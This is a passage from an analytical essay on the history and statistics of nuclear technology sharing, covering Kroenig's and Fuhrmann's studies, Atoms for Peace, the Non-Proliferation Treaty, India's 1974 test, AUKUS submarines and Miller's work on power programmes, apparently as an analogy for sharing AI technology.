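Kroenig's definition excludes that reversal. Sigal points out that there are very few cases, and that Kroenig excludes American help to Britain and France on the grounds that both already had the bomb and that the help covered only delivery vehicles. The point about delivery vehicles is wrong for Britain, since the 1958 agreement also covered warhead designs. In another review of the book, the nuclear historian Wellerstein (2012) adds the case of Britain's role in the wartime bomb project, which the United States accepted would lead to a British weapon. Kroenig does count Soviet help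 to China, but it contradicts his finding about powerful states, so he has to treat it as an exception. If all these cases counted, the superpowers would look much more willing to arm their allies than his results suggest.

Kroenig wanted to know why states help others get their first bomb, and Britain already had one by 1958, so it is fair to leave out the later help. But a government deciding whether to strengthen an ally would want to know about that help too.

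Wellerstein also doubts that every case has a single strategy behind it. French archives support Kroenig's account of France's help to Israel. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, but it is unclear whose strategy his sales served, and a sum that is small for a state may be very tempting to an individual. Michael makes a similar objection about money, citing North Korea's help to Syria.

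Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, asked the same question about civilian nuclear help, such as research reactors, fuel and training. He collected more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. His 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, describes the method in more detail. Each of its 140,884 observations covers one supplier, one possible recipient and one year, and records whether the two signed an agreement that year. The analysis controls for factors including wealth, distance and existing nuclear industry.

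| Feature of the pair | Yearly chance of an agreement without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Military alliance | 0.34% | 0.67% |
| Shared enemy | 0.35% | 0.42% |
| Armed conflict with each other | 0.36% | 0.13% |
| Recipient seeking nuclear weapons | 0.34% | 0.52% |
| Recipient in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 0.40% | 0.32% |

In the dissertation's estimates for pairs of countries that are average in every other respect, allies were about twice as likely to sign an agreement, and countries in conflict about a third as likely. Both results fit the theory of security externalities. A shared enemy had only a small effect, and the evidence for it was weak by the usual statistical standard. Suppliers were more likely to help countries that wanted the bomb and less likely to help those that had promised not to build one, so the wish to limit proliferation apparently did not guide most of these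 decisions.

Fuhrmann's figures show whom states chose to help, but not whether helping them served the supplier's interests. American nuclear cooperation with Iran from 1957 to 1979, one of his case studies, fits his theory because Iran was friendly to the United States and bordered the Soviet Union. In the 1960s the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to run it, but after the 1979 revolution the reactor belonged to a government hostile to the United States. Counting agreements also treats them all alike, although what suppliers delivered under them varied greatly.

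### Submarine reactors for Australia

The United States shared submarine reactors only with Britain until 2021, when the two countries formed the AUKUS pact with Australia. Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones, which can travel much further without surfacing.

The difficulty is that American and British submarines run on highly enriched uranium, which could also be used to make a bomb, and inspectors cannot easily check a reactor at sea. Article 14 of Australia's safeguards agreement allows special arrangements for military uses other than weapons. In June 2026, Australia's delegate told the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that talks on such an arrangement were still going on (*Agenda item 11*, 2026).

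To limit the risk, the partners plan to share finished power units but not the skill of making their fuel. Australia will receive the fuel inside complete, welded units, and has said it will not enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make fuel for the submarines. The Australian Submarine Agency's *International agreements* adds that the units for the new class of submarine will not need refuelling.

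The new submarine class that Britain and Australia will both build passed its preliminary design review on 1 July 2026, three months early (Langford 2026, *New nuclear sub design review finished ahead of schedule*). In October the Pentagon named USS Colorado as the first American submarine that will operate from Western Australia (Ceder 2026, *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*). Up to four American submarines and one British one are to rotate through there from 2027. Australia also expects to buy three second-hand American submarines from 2032 (Space War, *US submarine group to arrive in Australia this year*).

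The United States gains a port closer to the South China Sea and Australian money for its shipyards. It mostly gives up submarines, which it already has too few of. In November 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, concluded that the sales could shrink the American attack submarine force through 2060. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, answered "They are wrong" and pointed to rising American production (Reuters, *Australia Criticizes US Congressional Budget Office Over AUKUS Comments*, 2026). The programme will cost Australia A$368 billion over three decades. Also in November, an unofficial Australian inquiry led mostly by critics of the pact called for an end to it (McIlroy, *Aukus is 'worst, riskiest and most costly' Australian defence decision ever*, 2026).

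No submarine has been delivered yet, so it is too early to know whether the bargain will strengthen the alliance as much as its supporters hope. South Korea, another ally, has already obtained a similar promise. The United States had refused for years to approve South Korean nuclear submarines because it feared proliferation, but President Trump agreed to them in October 2025. South Korea now plans to build its own by the mid-2030s, according to *The U.S. ally getting nuclear submarines with no AUKUS deal* (Dingwall, 2026).

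## Sharing in return for restraint: Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The McMahon Act of 1946 kept nuclear secrets from Britain and stopped American companies from selling civilian nuclear technology to anyone. In December 1953 the United States changed course with Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. Aschenbrenner wants a similar exchange for AI, as does O'Keefe in "Chips for Peace". The nuclear exchange is the best evidence on whether states will accept restraint in return for technology, because it has lasted more than seventy years and includes a serious failure in India.

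### Why Washington gave up secrecy

By 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, and in August of that year the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. In *Atoms for Peace*, his speech to the United Nations on 8 December, President Eisenhower (1953) said that the American monopoly had ended several years earlier and that other countries, "possibly all others", would eventually share the knowledge.

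Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) to an international agency, which would allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity. Talks on international control had failed in 1946, partly because Moscow would not accept intrusive inspections, but his plan could start without agreement on inspections. According to *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*, a critical essay from Three Mile Island Alert, the superpowers never made the joint contributions. Most nuclear assistance went directly from one country to another.

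Other countries were already selling nuclear technology. Gheorghe (2019) writes in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden had few qualms about selling reactors because they expected the superpowers to deal with the spread of weapons. France signed a nuclear agreement with India in 1951. American officials also feared that Moscow would soon make similar offers and win a propaganda victory in the developing world, as Peter Lavoy explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*.

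Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, explain the change by how each superpower competed for the loyalty of less powerful states. They identify three mechanisms:

- **Competitive shaming:** Soviet criticism embarrassed the United States in front of these states and pushed it to offer something peaceful.
- **Outbidding:** the Soviet Union responded with a sharing programme of its own.
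- **Cooperation between the blocs:** both superpowers helped to found the IAEA in 1957, because nuclear sharing could weaken their hold over their own clients.

The evidence for shaming is good. Officials argued that exports would disprove the Communist charge that the United States cared only about the destructive uses of the atom. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) shows how much the programme's image mattered. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared the consequences if the American offer turned out to be "a dud and a bluff". Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, thought it would be a terrible mistake to let the Soviet Union even draw level in peaceful uses. Lewis Strauss, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, listed what the United States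 had already done, including a sale of heavy water to India. The participants worried about cost and about showing advanced designs to foreign scientists, but the memorandum does not record anyone asking whether a buyer might use the help to make a bomb.

The superpowers' efforts to outbid each other explain less of the sharing. Moscow announced a limited sharing programme for some countries in its bloc early in 1955, but *The Soviet Union and the Atom*, an American Cold War study, also attributes that programme to a more flexible foreign policy after Stalin's death and to growing Soviet supplies of nuclear material. In a paper for the Wilson Center, Shen and Xia conclude from Chinese sources that Nikita Khrushchev agreed to help China in 1954 because he wanted Mao's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin.

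Colgan and Miller present their case study as a plausibility test, and it does not rule out other motives. Drogan (2011), in *Atoms for Peace, US foreign policy and the globalization of nuclear technology*, adds that the programme served to calm public fears of nuclear technology, help American business and strengthen alliances. Gheorghe thinks both superpowers sold reactors mainly to shape a market they could not stop. Only the motive Gheorghe describes gave officials much reason to press a friendly buyer about weapons.

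### What buyers received and what they promised

Congress revised the law in August 1954 to allow nuclear exports to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. In a secret progress report, the State Department and AEC (1957) counted 43 cooperation agreements. Twelve countries had ordered sixteen research reactors, which are small reactors for experiments and training, from American companies. A school at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago had trained 116 foreigners from 34 countries. The United States had published a large amount of reactor research and set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for use abroad.

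Uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits easily, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Most American reactor designs needed fuel with a higher share, which only an enrichment plant could produce. Bomb designers usually want about 90%. The United States limited nearly all exported fuel to 20%, which is too dilute for a practical bomb. It later relaxed this limit, which allowed Iran's research reactor to run on weapons-grade uranium.

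A reactor also produces bomb material, because some of the uranium-238 that makes up the rest of the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A chemical plant can then separate the plutonium from the used fuel, which is called reprocessing. American policy therefore "ordinarily" required buyers to have their used fuel processed in the United States or under an acceptable international arrangement. Buyers also had to keep accounts and accept inspections. The United States offered to buy the plutonium at $12 a gram and promised to use it only for peaceful purposes.

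Inspectors check a buyer's promise mainly through accounting. The operator declares how much material it has. Inspectors take the opening stock, add deliveries, subtract shipments and compare the result with what they find. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. This works well at a reactor, where inspectors can count the fuel rods. It is harder at a reprocessing plant, where plutonium flows through pipes in solution. If a plant separates 1,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, the accounts can be off by 10 kilograms, more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Accounting also covers only declared material, so it may miss a secret plant.

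Fuel gave suppliers another way to enforce the promise. A reactor that needs enriched uranium eventually stops if deliveries stop, and in the 1950s few countries could enrich uranium. But a buyer could avoid this dependence by choosing a reactor that runs on natural uranium, such as one that uses heavy water to slow the neutrons. Its owner could then fuel it from any uranium mine. In 1957 the State Department and the AEC noticed that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, seemed to be planning independent sources of nuclear material, which would leave them relatively free of American influence.

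### The treaty makes the exchange general

Early agreements between a supplier and a buyer covered only what the supplier had provided. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, went further. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, including any they produced themselves. Members that had already tested weapons promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline. Members also agreed to cooperate on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The two superpowers had first settled a dispute over nuclear sharing within NATO. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats this as a successful case of cooperation between rival great powers.

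The treaty was weak at first, like a "white picket fence", writes Carl Robichaud, who has long funded nuclear security work, in the magazine Asterisk. France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa did not join. Staying out even had an advantage, because an outsider could still buy a reactor with safeguards on that reactor alone, while a member had to open all its nuclear activities to inspection.

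States also had reasons to join the treaty other than access to technology. The United States and the Soviet Union offered allies protection if they gave up the bomb, and Robichaud thinks the growing norm against nuclear weapons may have mattered even more. Sharing technology therefore can't explain all of the treaty's success.

### How India got its plutonium

India never joined the treaty, and the help that mattered most came before the treaty existed. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to build a research reactor, CIRUS, near Bombay as part of an aid programme. The United States sold India ten tons of heavy water for it, four years before the reactor was complete. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier required inspections. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so India could make the fuel itself.

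India also needed a reprocessing plant. Gheorghe reports that an American company, Vitro International, contributed to its design, apparently without needing a government licence. India separated its first plutonium in 1964, the year of China's first nuclear test. In May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its promise.

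American officials had known of the danger. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired an advisory committee to the AEC, told the State Department that without effective controls even a country like India "would go into the weapons business" once it had plutonium. In 1957 the State Department and AEC wrote that India seemed determined to avoid safeguards. They also noted that American policy aimed only to prevent misuse of the fissile material the United States supplied, although the material buyers produced with American equipment was at least as important.

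Competition between suppliers helps explain why they did not insist. Gheorghe argues that a buyer with several possible suppliers can get a lower price, a better product and looser conditions, because a supplier known for strict checks loses contracts. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, understood this. India let Britain learn enough about its talks with France to worry about losing the deal, and in 1955 Britain provided the design for India's first research reactor on better terms than the French offered. In the same year Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow while the United States was arranging to supply another reactor. Indian officials later told the Americans what the Soviet Union could offer.

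However, when Bhabha asked in 1955 for a power reactor without "onerous" safeguards, the United States refused to consider a sale unless India accepted them. India eventually did, and most of the $93 million in American loans and grants to its nuclear programme up to 1974 paid for the power station at Tarapur. Tarapur had inspectors, but CIRUS, the reactor that produced the plutonium for the 1974 test, did not. This suggests that the conditions of a sale mattered, although CIRUS was also older and better suited to making bomb material.

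The United States probably had its best chance to demand inspections at CIRUS when it sold the heavy water. According to Gheorghe, American analysts acknowledged that India might have bought it elsewhere if it had not needed it so early. Washington could have asked for inspections in return for faster delivery, though Bhabha might have refused and turned to another supplier.

### How suppliers tightened the terms

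By the mid-1970s the problem had spread beyond India. France hoped to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea, and Brazil was asking several suppliers, including West Germany, for the means to produce its own nuclear fuel. In response to the Indian test, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and other exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In January 1976 its members agreed not to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that did not have them, and to attach strict inspections to any sale they did make. They could still compete to sell reactors, but under safeguards.

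France and West Germany at first opposed joining but gave in under pressure from both superpowers. *Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026), a study of European nuclear exports to Asia in the 1970s, finds that Canada turned decisively to restraint after the Indian test, while French attitudes persisted despite pressure.

South Korea's attempt to get reprocessing technology shows how suppliers could use their leverage once they worked together. In 1969 President Nixon began to reduce American military commitments in Asia, and South Korea started looking for the means to build a bomb. It approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. The United States threatened to withhold funding for reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. Canada threatened to deny South Korea its reactors, and France agreed to withdraw its offer if it was compensated. In January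 1976 South Korea began to back down.

Gheorghe contrasts this with India's success two decades earlier. Unlike India, South Korea relied on American troops, but Gheorghe argues that threats to abandon an ally seldom work if the ally can buy what it needs for a bomb. South Korea and its suppliers came under pressure at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each kind of pressure contributed.

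Gheorghe also compares the spread of nuclear weapons across periods. Of the ten countries that had acquired them by 2014, seven did so by 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one after that. The first three, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had bombs before much of a nuclear market existed, so including them overstates the danger of early competition. Without them, the pace still falls from about one new nuclear state every five or six years to one every eight, and then to one in 24 years. Gheorghe's theory predicts this slowdown, but the treaty, alliance guarantees and sanctions also changed over these decades, and there are too few cases to separate their effects.

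Restrictions on nuclear sales worked better when suppliers agreed on them than when one country imposed them alone. In 1978 the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities a condition of American exports. India refused, and in 1982 France took over the supply of fuel for India's Tarapur reactors. Other major suppliers adopted the American condition only after 1991, when inspectors found a secret weapons programme in Iraq. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from the condition. India had stayed out of the treaty and tested bombs, so allowing it to buy foreign reactors weakened the reason to accept the treaty's terms.

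Iraq also showed the limits of inspecting only what a state declares, as did Romania. In 1967 Romania's prime minister told Soviet leaders that his country would probably build nuclear weapons if it could, and the Soviet Union offered a power station to dissuade him. Romania joined the treaty, but in the 1990s the IAEA learned that it had secretly separated plutonium. The Additional Protocol, a stricter voluntary agreement, gives inspectors more information and better access. Robichaud counts 140 states that have accepted it. Meanwhile, A. Q. Khan's sales came from Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

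### A purchase of restraint or a head start

Critics of Atoms for Peace say that it made the bomb cheaper and easier to get. The Three Mile Island Alert essay says that France, Russia, Britain and India made bombs with "peaceful" dual-use power plants, and that eight more countries tried. But Britain and the Soviet Union had the bomb before Eisenhower's speech, so the programme cannot be the reason they got it. The Arms Control Association essay, which is more careful, accepts that Israel, India and Pakistan used American help for military purposes, and that India and Pakistan would have found it much harder to build a bomb without the programme.

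It also makes the case for Atoms for Peace, under which the IAEA, safeguards and the principle that governments should regulate nuclear trade all began. These helped to detect and stop military programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. That comparison overstates the programme's success, because early forecasters tended to assume that any country able to build a bomb would do so. The number of countries that could have built one and chose not to is better evidence of restraint, though it does not show that supplying reactors caused that restraint. Scholars disagree about whether the statistics show that civilian help made weapons more likely across all recipients.

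Whether the United States was right to sell depends largely on what buyers could have got elsewhere. India already had a French agreement, British and Canadian offers and an invitation from Moscow. American refusal would have slowed India, perhaps by several years, but would not have stopped it. It would also have left other suppliers, who often asked for less, to set the rules. Given its 1957 goals, which included leadership and unity among its allies as well as preventing misuse, the United States had reason to sell, but less reason to sell as freely as it did.

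The argument that other countries would have sold nuclear technology anyway does not excuse the United States where it created the demand. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan had no nuclear programme before Atoms for Peace, and the Arms Control Association essay holds the United States responsible for stimulating their interest. Two of the four military programmes that the essay says later controls stopped were therefore in countries that the United States had encouraged to take up nuclear technology.

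## Did civilian nuclear help spread the bomb?

India's 1974 test showed that civilian nuclear help can lead to a bomb, but one case isn't enough to estimate the risk. Political scientists have tried to measure it with data on nearly every country since the Second World War. For each country and year, they record what help the country had received, whether it was trying to build nuclear weapons and whether it succeeded. The main difficulty is that few countries ever tried. The political scientist Christopher Way counts seventeen that pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, so a result can disappear if a researcher classifies two or three of them differently.

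### Civil agreements and technical aid

Fuhrmann used his records of more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements to study both whom suppliers chose and what recipients did after getting help. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) finds that countries that received civilian help between 1950 and 2000 were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb. The link was strongest for countries that also faced a security threat. The physicist John Holdren had suggested a reason in 1983. A country with a nuclear industry can build a bomb more cheaply, so it may do so in response to a provocation that would not have persuaded it to start from nothing.

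Fuhrmann finds that training scientists and building research or power reactors also raised the risk of proliferation, though suppliers generally regarded this help as harmless. He concludes that any nuclear assistance can be misused, and that the United States and other suppliers should reconsider how much they give.

Fuhrmann's measure includes agreements that led to little. More than twenty countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power but had not begun to build a power station by 2003. His dissertation also found that suppliers were more likely to sign with countries already seeking the bomb, so some of the link between help and weapons may exist because those countries went looking for help. The order of events is easier to see in his short histories of India and Pakistan, but both countries built a bomb, so these cases can't show how often help did not lead to one.

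In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in the IAEA's technical aid to its members. Countries that received aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium mining to the treatment of used fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the agency, which also carries out inspections. But a government that secretly wants a bomb has a particular reason to ask for fuel-cycle aid, so the same doubt about whether aid causes countries to seek weapons applies here, perhaps more strongly.

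### Help with the bomb itself

Sensitive nuclear assistance should be more dangerous than civilian help, and *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) finds that it has a large effect on proliferation. In the paper's data from 1945 to 2000, twelve countries received such assistance. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, including three of the twelve (China, Israel and Pakistan).

Kroenig gives four reasons why sensitive nuclear assistance matters: the recipient can skip the design stage, learn from people who have already made the mistakes, save money, and finish before other countries have time to apply pressure. China gave Pakistan a bomb design as well as enrichment technology, and its technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant worked. Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991 and failed at one after another.

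Kroenig estimates that, after allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, a country with sensitive assistance was about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year as a similar country without it. Some of that gap could exist because many countries without help never wanted a bomb. When he limits the comparison to eighteen countries with weapons programmes, the estimate falls to about four times. In a third test, he pairs each recipient with the most similar country that received no help, and the estimate is about thirteen times.

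All three estimates depend on the same three countries. Kroenig's result holds if he removes any one of them, but it is no longer statistically significant if he removes any two. Eight of the twelve recipients, including Japan, Brazil and Egypt, never acquired a bomb. North Korea acquired one in 2006, after his data end. Industrial capacity had a much larger effect than foreign help, multiplying the risk by about thirty. The paired comparison matches countries on wealth and rivalries but not on how badly their leaders wanted a bomb. France helped Israel because both governments saw a use for an Israeli bomb, so it is hard to separate the effect of the help from that of Israel's own determination.

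In a footnote, Kroenig also finds that countries that had received help with ordinary research and power reactors were, if anything, less likely to acquire the bomb. He suggests that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of civilian nuclear help for a promise not to build weapons may be working. Fuhrmann reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same kind of help.

India is a problem for Kroenig's distinction. The plutonium for its 1974 test came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, but India is not among his twelve recipients because his list of sensitive technologies does not include reactors. Kroenig concedes that the distinction is often fuzzy in practice. Bernstein and Gerami (2012), in *Proliferation Risks of Civilian Nuclear Power Programs*, see the main danger in the fuel cycle, which can supply material, technology and expertise for weapons. They do not consider power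 stations themselves a high risk, because making weapons material from their fuel is difficult.

### Countries with nuclear power stations

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller studies power stations separately. He counts a country as having an energy programme if it has a power reactor running or under construction. He uses Way's definition of pursuing a bomb, which requires a serious step such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology that has no other use.

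Between 1945 and 2009, 28 states had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued the bomb. This count slightly overstates the evidence that such programmes don't lead to weapons, because seven states inherited their reactors at independence and four never finished one. But the other seventeen include Japan, Finland and both Germanys, which all had reason to feel threatened.

Ten of the seventeen countries that pursued weapons had an energy programme at some point during the attempt. In France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan, work on the first power reactor began after the weapons programme did. The energy programme came first in Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan, though only Argentina had a reactor running before its weapons programme began. Even these cases are uncertain, because scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb, and Iran had stopped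 work on its power station when it began its weapons programme during the war with Iraq.

Miller then compares how often countries with and without energy programmes started to pursue weapons, and the raw figures are worse for nuclear power than his list of peaceful countries suggests. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20% for other countries. These rates are based on only about four and eleven starts, so a few cases could change them substantially. If he counts only countries with a running reactor, their rate is lower than that of the others, at 0.17% against 0.25%.

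Countries with power stations also tend to be richer and more industrial, which itself makes a bomb easier to build. To separate these effects, Miller runs nine regressions, using three measures of an energy programme and three sets of control variables. Seven of the estimates are negative, meaning that energy programmes are associated with fewer weapons programmes, but none of the nine is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the model that includes power reactors under construction and controls for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme are 40% higher with an energy programme, while industrial capacity multiplies the odds by more than seven.

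With so few weapons programmes, these regressions could easily miss a real effect. Miller acknowledges this but argues that if energy programmes were a strong cause, the estimates should still be large and positive, even if imprecise. His results are good evidence against a large effect, but they cannot rule out a moderate one, such as a 40% increase, which would matter to a supplier selling to dozens of countries.

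Miller's outcome, whether a country acquired weapons, also leaves out some of the harm. Twenty-one countries have built enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring weapons, and fifteen of them had energy programmes. Such a country could build a bomb quickly if it decided to. Miller replies that a country without a finished bomb cannot start a nuclear war, but its neighbours may still feel less safe.

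### Why a power station might hold a country back

Miller accepts that a power programme gives a country useful skills, but he thinks two political effects offset them: other governments watch the country more closely, and it has more to lose from sanctions.

A country that builds nuclear power stations buys from foreign companies, employs scientists whom spies can follow, and usually admits inspectors. Miller tests whether this exposes weapons programmes, using sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries that were pursuing the bomb. He also compares how often the United States imposed sanctions on countries with and without nuclear energy programmes.

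| Countries pursuing nuclear weapons | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years under American nonproliferation sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |

American analysts were right about a third of the time, whether or not a country had nuclear power stations. But they were much more alarmed about countries that did, and alarm leads to pressure. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq could have a weapons capability by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier sold it a large reactor, but Iraq went on to develop enrichment largely unnoticed. The sample of assessments may be biased, because governments choose which ones to declassify.

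Sanctions hurt these countries more because most power reactors need enriched fuel, which few countries make. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, and only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Sweden designed its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to keep open the option of a bomb, since the programme would produce plutonium as a by-product. But it relied on American heavy water, and using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that reactors running on enriched American fuel made more financial sense. The United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage this. American supplies were one of several reasons Sweden gave up the bomb.

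Taiwan started its weapons programme first and its energy programme shortly afterwards. In 1977, most of the officials who met to discuss American demands said Taiwan had to accept them. They expected nuclear power to provide half of Taiwan's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel.

Miller calls Sweden, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea easy cases for his theory, because all four were friendly to the United States and some relied on it for defence. The threat of sanctions was missing or ineffective for the four countries that built a bomb while running energy programmes. Washington never threatened France with sanctions. South African leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb. India and Pakistan faced sanctions in the late 1970s, but the United States waived them when other interests seemed more important. A threat to cut off supplies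 therefore works only if the supplier is willing to carry it out.

This pressure also works only if the supplier still has customers. By 2017 American companies had won export orders for only four of the sixty reactors under construction around the world, and Russia had become the dominant seller. Miller expects the United States to rely more on other kinds of pressure, such as financial sanctions, but does not claim they will work as well.

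### How both findings can be right

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they count different things. Fuhrmann's data includes agreements as small as training a few physicists, which Miller doesn't count as an energy programme. Miller also excludes research reactors, such as the one India used to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test.

Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons, according to Way. All five signed agreements on nuclear power, but none began to build a power reactor between 1945 and 2003, the years covered by Fuhrmann's data on these agreements. Fuhrmann therefore counts them as countries that received cooperation and sought the bomb, while Miller counts them as countries that sought it without an energy programme, so the same five cases support both results.

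Miller explains the difference by how much a country would lose if its supplier cut it off. A training course or a research reactor gives a country knowledge, and losing further help would do it little harm. A power programme also gives knowledge, but it leaves the country dependent on foreign fuel and parts for years, and a cut-off can damage its whole economy. If Miller is right, modest help is in one respect riskier than a large project, because it gives the supplier so little leverage. He does not test this directly, since he never compares the two kinds of help in the same model, but his explanation fits Brown and Kaplow's result. It also fits India, which could run CIRUS on its own uranium and had little to fear from Canada once the reactor was built.

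### Who asks for help, and who gets it

The studies compare countries that received nuclear help with countries that did not, but countries did not receive help at random. Those that wanted a bomb had reason to seek help, which makes it look more dangerous than it was, but suppliers could refuse customers they suspected of wanting one, which has the opposite effect. Miller looked for cases in which other countries blocked a power reactor. He found attempts to block reactors in Libya and Iran, and only the attempt in Libya succeeded. Both countries already had weapons programmes, so he thinks that refusals did not distort his results much. Governments with no interest in weapons may also be the most willing to build power stations under inspection, which would make help with power stations look safer than it was.

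It is also hard to tell whether the conditions that suppliers attach change what countries do. An essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank, uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. Some countries never wanted a bomb, so they lost nothing by promising not to build one. Others wanted a bomb but joined under pressure, and then found that inspections made building one too difficult. The treaty changed only what the second group did, but governments in that group have good reason to claim they never wanted a bomb.

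According to the essay, six of thirteen statistical studies found that treaty members were less likely to seek or acquire weapons, and seven found mixed results or no clear link. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) make the most careful attempt to solve the problem. They estimate how likely each country was to join in each year, then compare members with non-members that had a similar likelihood. Non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and members had a 1.14% chance. An unmeasured difference between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse this result. But the data would miss secret ambitions, so the treaty's true effect may be smaller than these figures imply.

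### Could the recipients have done it alone?

Controls on nuclear technology are also less effective if countries can develop it themselves. In 2014 the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp, a former adviser to the State Department, argued that most countries now can. His example is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium. The spinning moves the heavier uranium-238 in the gas towards the wall, leaving a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235 near the centre. Passing the gas through many centrifuges in a row enriches it further.

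Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied how twenty countries developed centrifuges. He concludes that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials. *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2014 Nextgov article, reports his finding that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Most countries that developed the machines on their own did so undetected. MIT News reports Kemp's view that today's nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. He wants governments to do more to address the reasons states seek the bomb.

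Kroenig's examples suggest that centrifuges are harder to master than Kemp argues. Inexperienced engineers struggle to stop the cylinders from crashing, and Iraq's attempt failed despite years of spending. Pakistan started with enrichment know-how that a scientist in its nuclear programme stole from a civilian project in the Netherlands (Hibbs 2021), and Chinese technicians helped later. Timing helps reconcile the two views. Kemp himself accepts that lack of access to technology held countries back until the 1970s and 1980s. Soviet help to China and French help to Israel came before then, when a refusal could still have delayed a bomb by years.

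In the earlier inequality, q was low for enrichment and reprocessing in the 1950s and has risen since. This weakens the case for relying on controls today, but it does not excuse suppliers who gave away enrichment and reprocessing plants when few countries could build them.

Refusing to sell power stations is also less useful if Kemp is right. A country that cannot buy them may build centrifuges in secret, and suppliers then have no inspectors there and no fuel deliveries to stop. Miller therefore advises the United States to sell more reactors. He would discourage enrichment and reprocessing through quiet diplomacy and the threat of sanctions rather than make every buyer publicly renounce them, because buyers who dislike that condition can buy from Russia.

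The evidence that nuclear help spread the bomb is clearest for weapon designs, weapons-grade material, and enrichment or reprocessing plants, especially when the recipient faces a serious threat. It is much weaker for power stations that run on imported fuel under inspection. Research reactors and training fall in between, and Fuhrmann and Kroenig disagree about them. The kind of help and its conditions therefore appear to matter more than whether a state shared anything.

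## Sharing safety technology with a rival: locks for nuclear weapons

A state may want to help even an enemy make its nuclear weapons less likely to explode by accident or without authorization. If a Soviet officer had launched a missile without permission in 1962, it would have killed as many Americans as one launched on orders, and Washington might have retaliated as if Moscow had planned it. In the earlier inequality, B is the reduction in danger to the sharing state. H can be small, because a better lock adds nothing to the number or power of the enemy's warheads.

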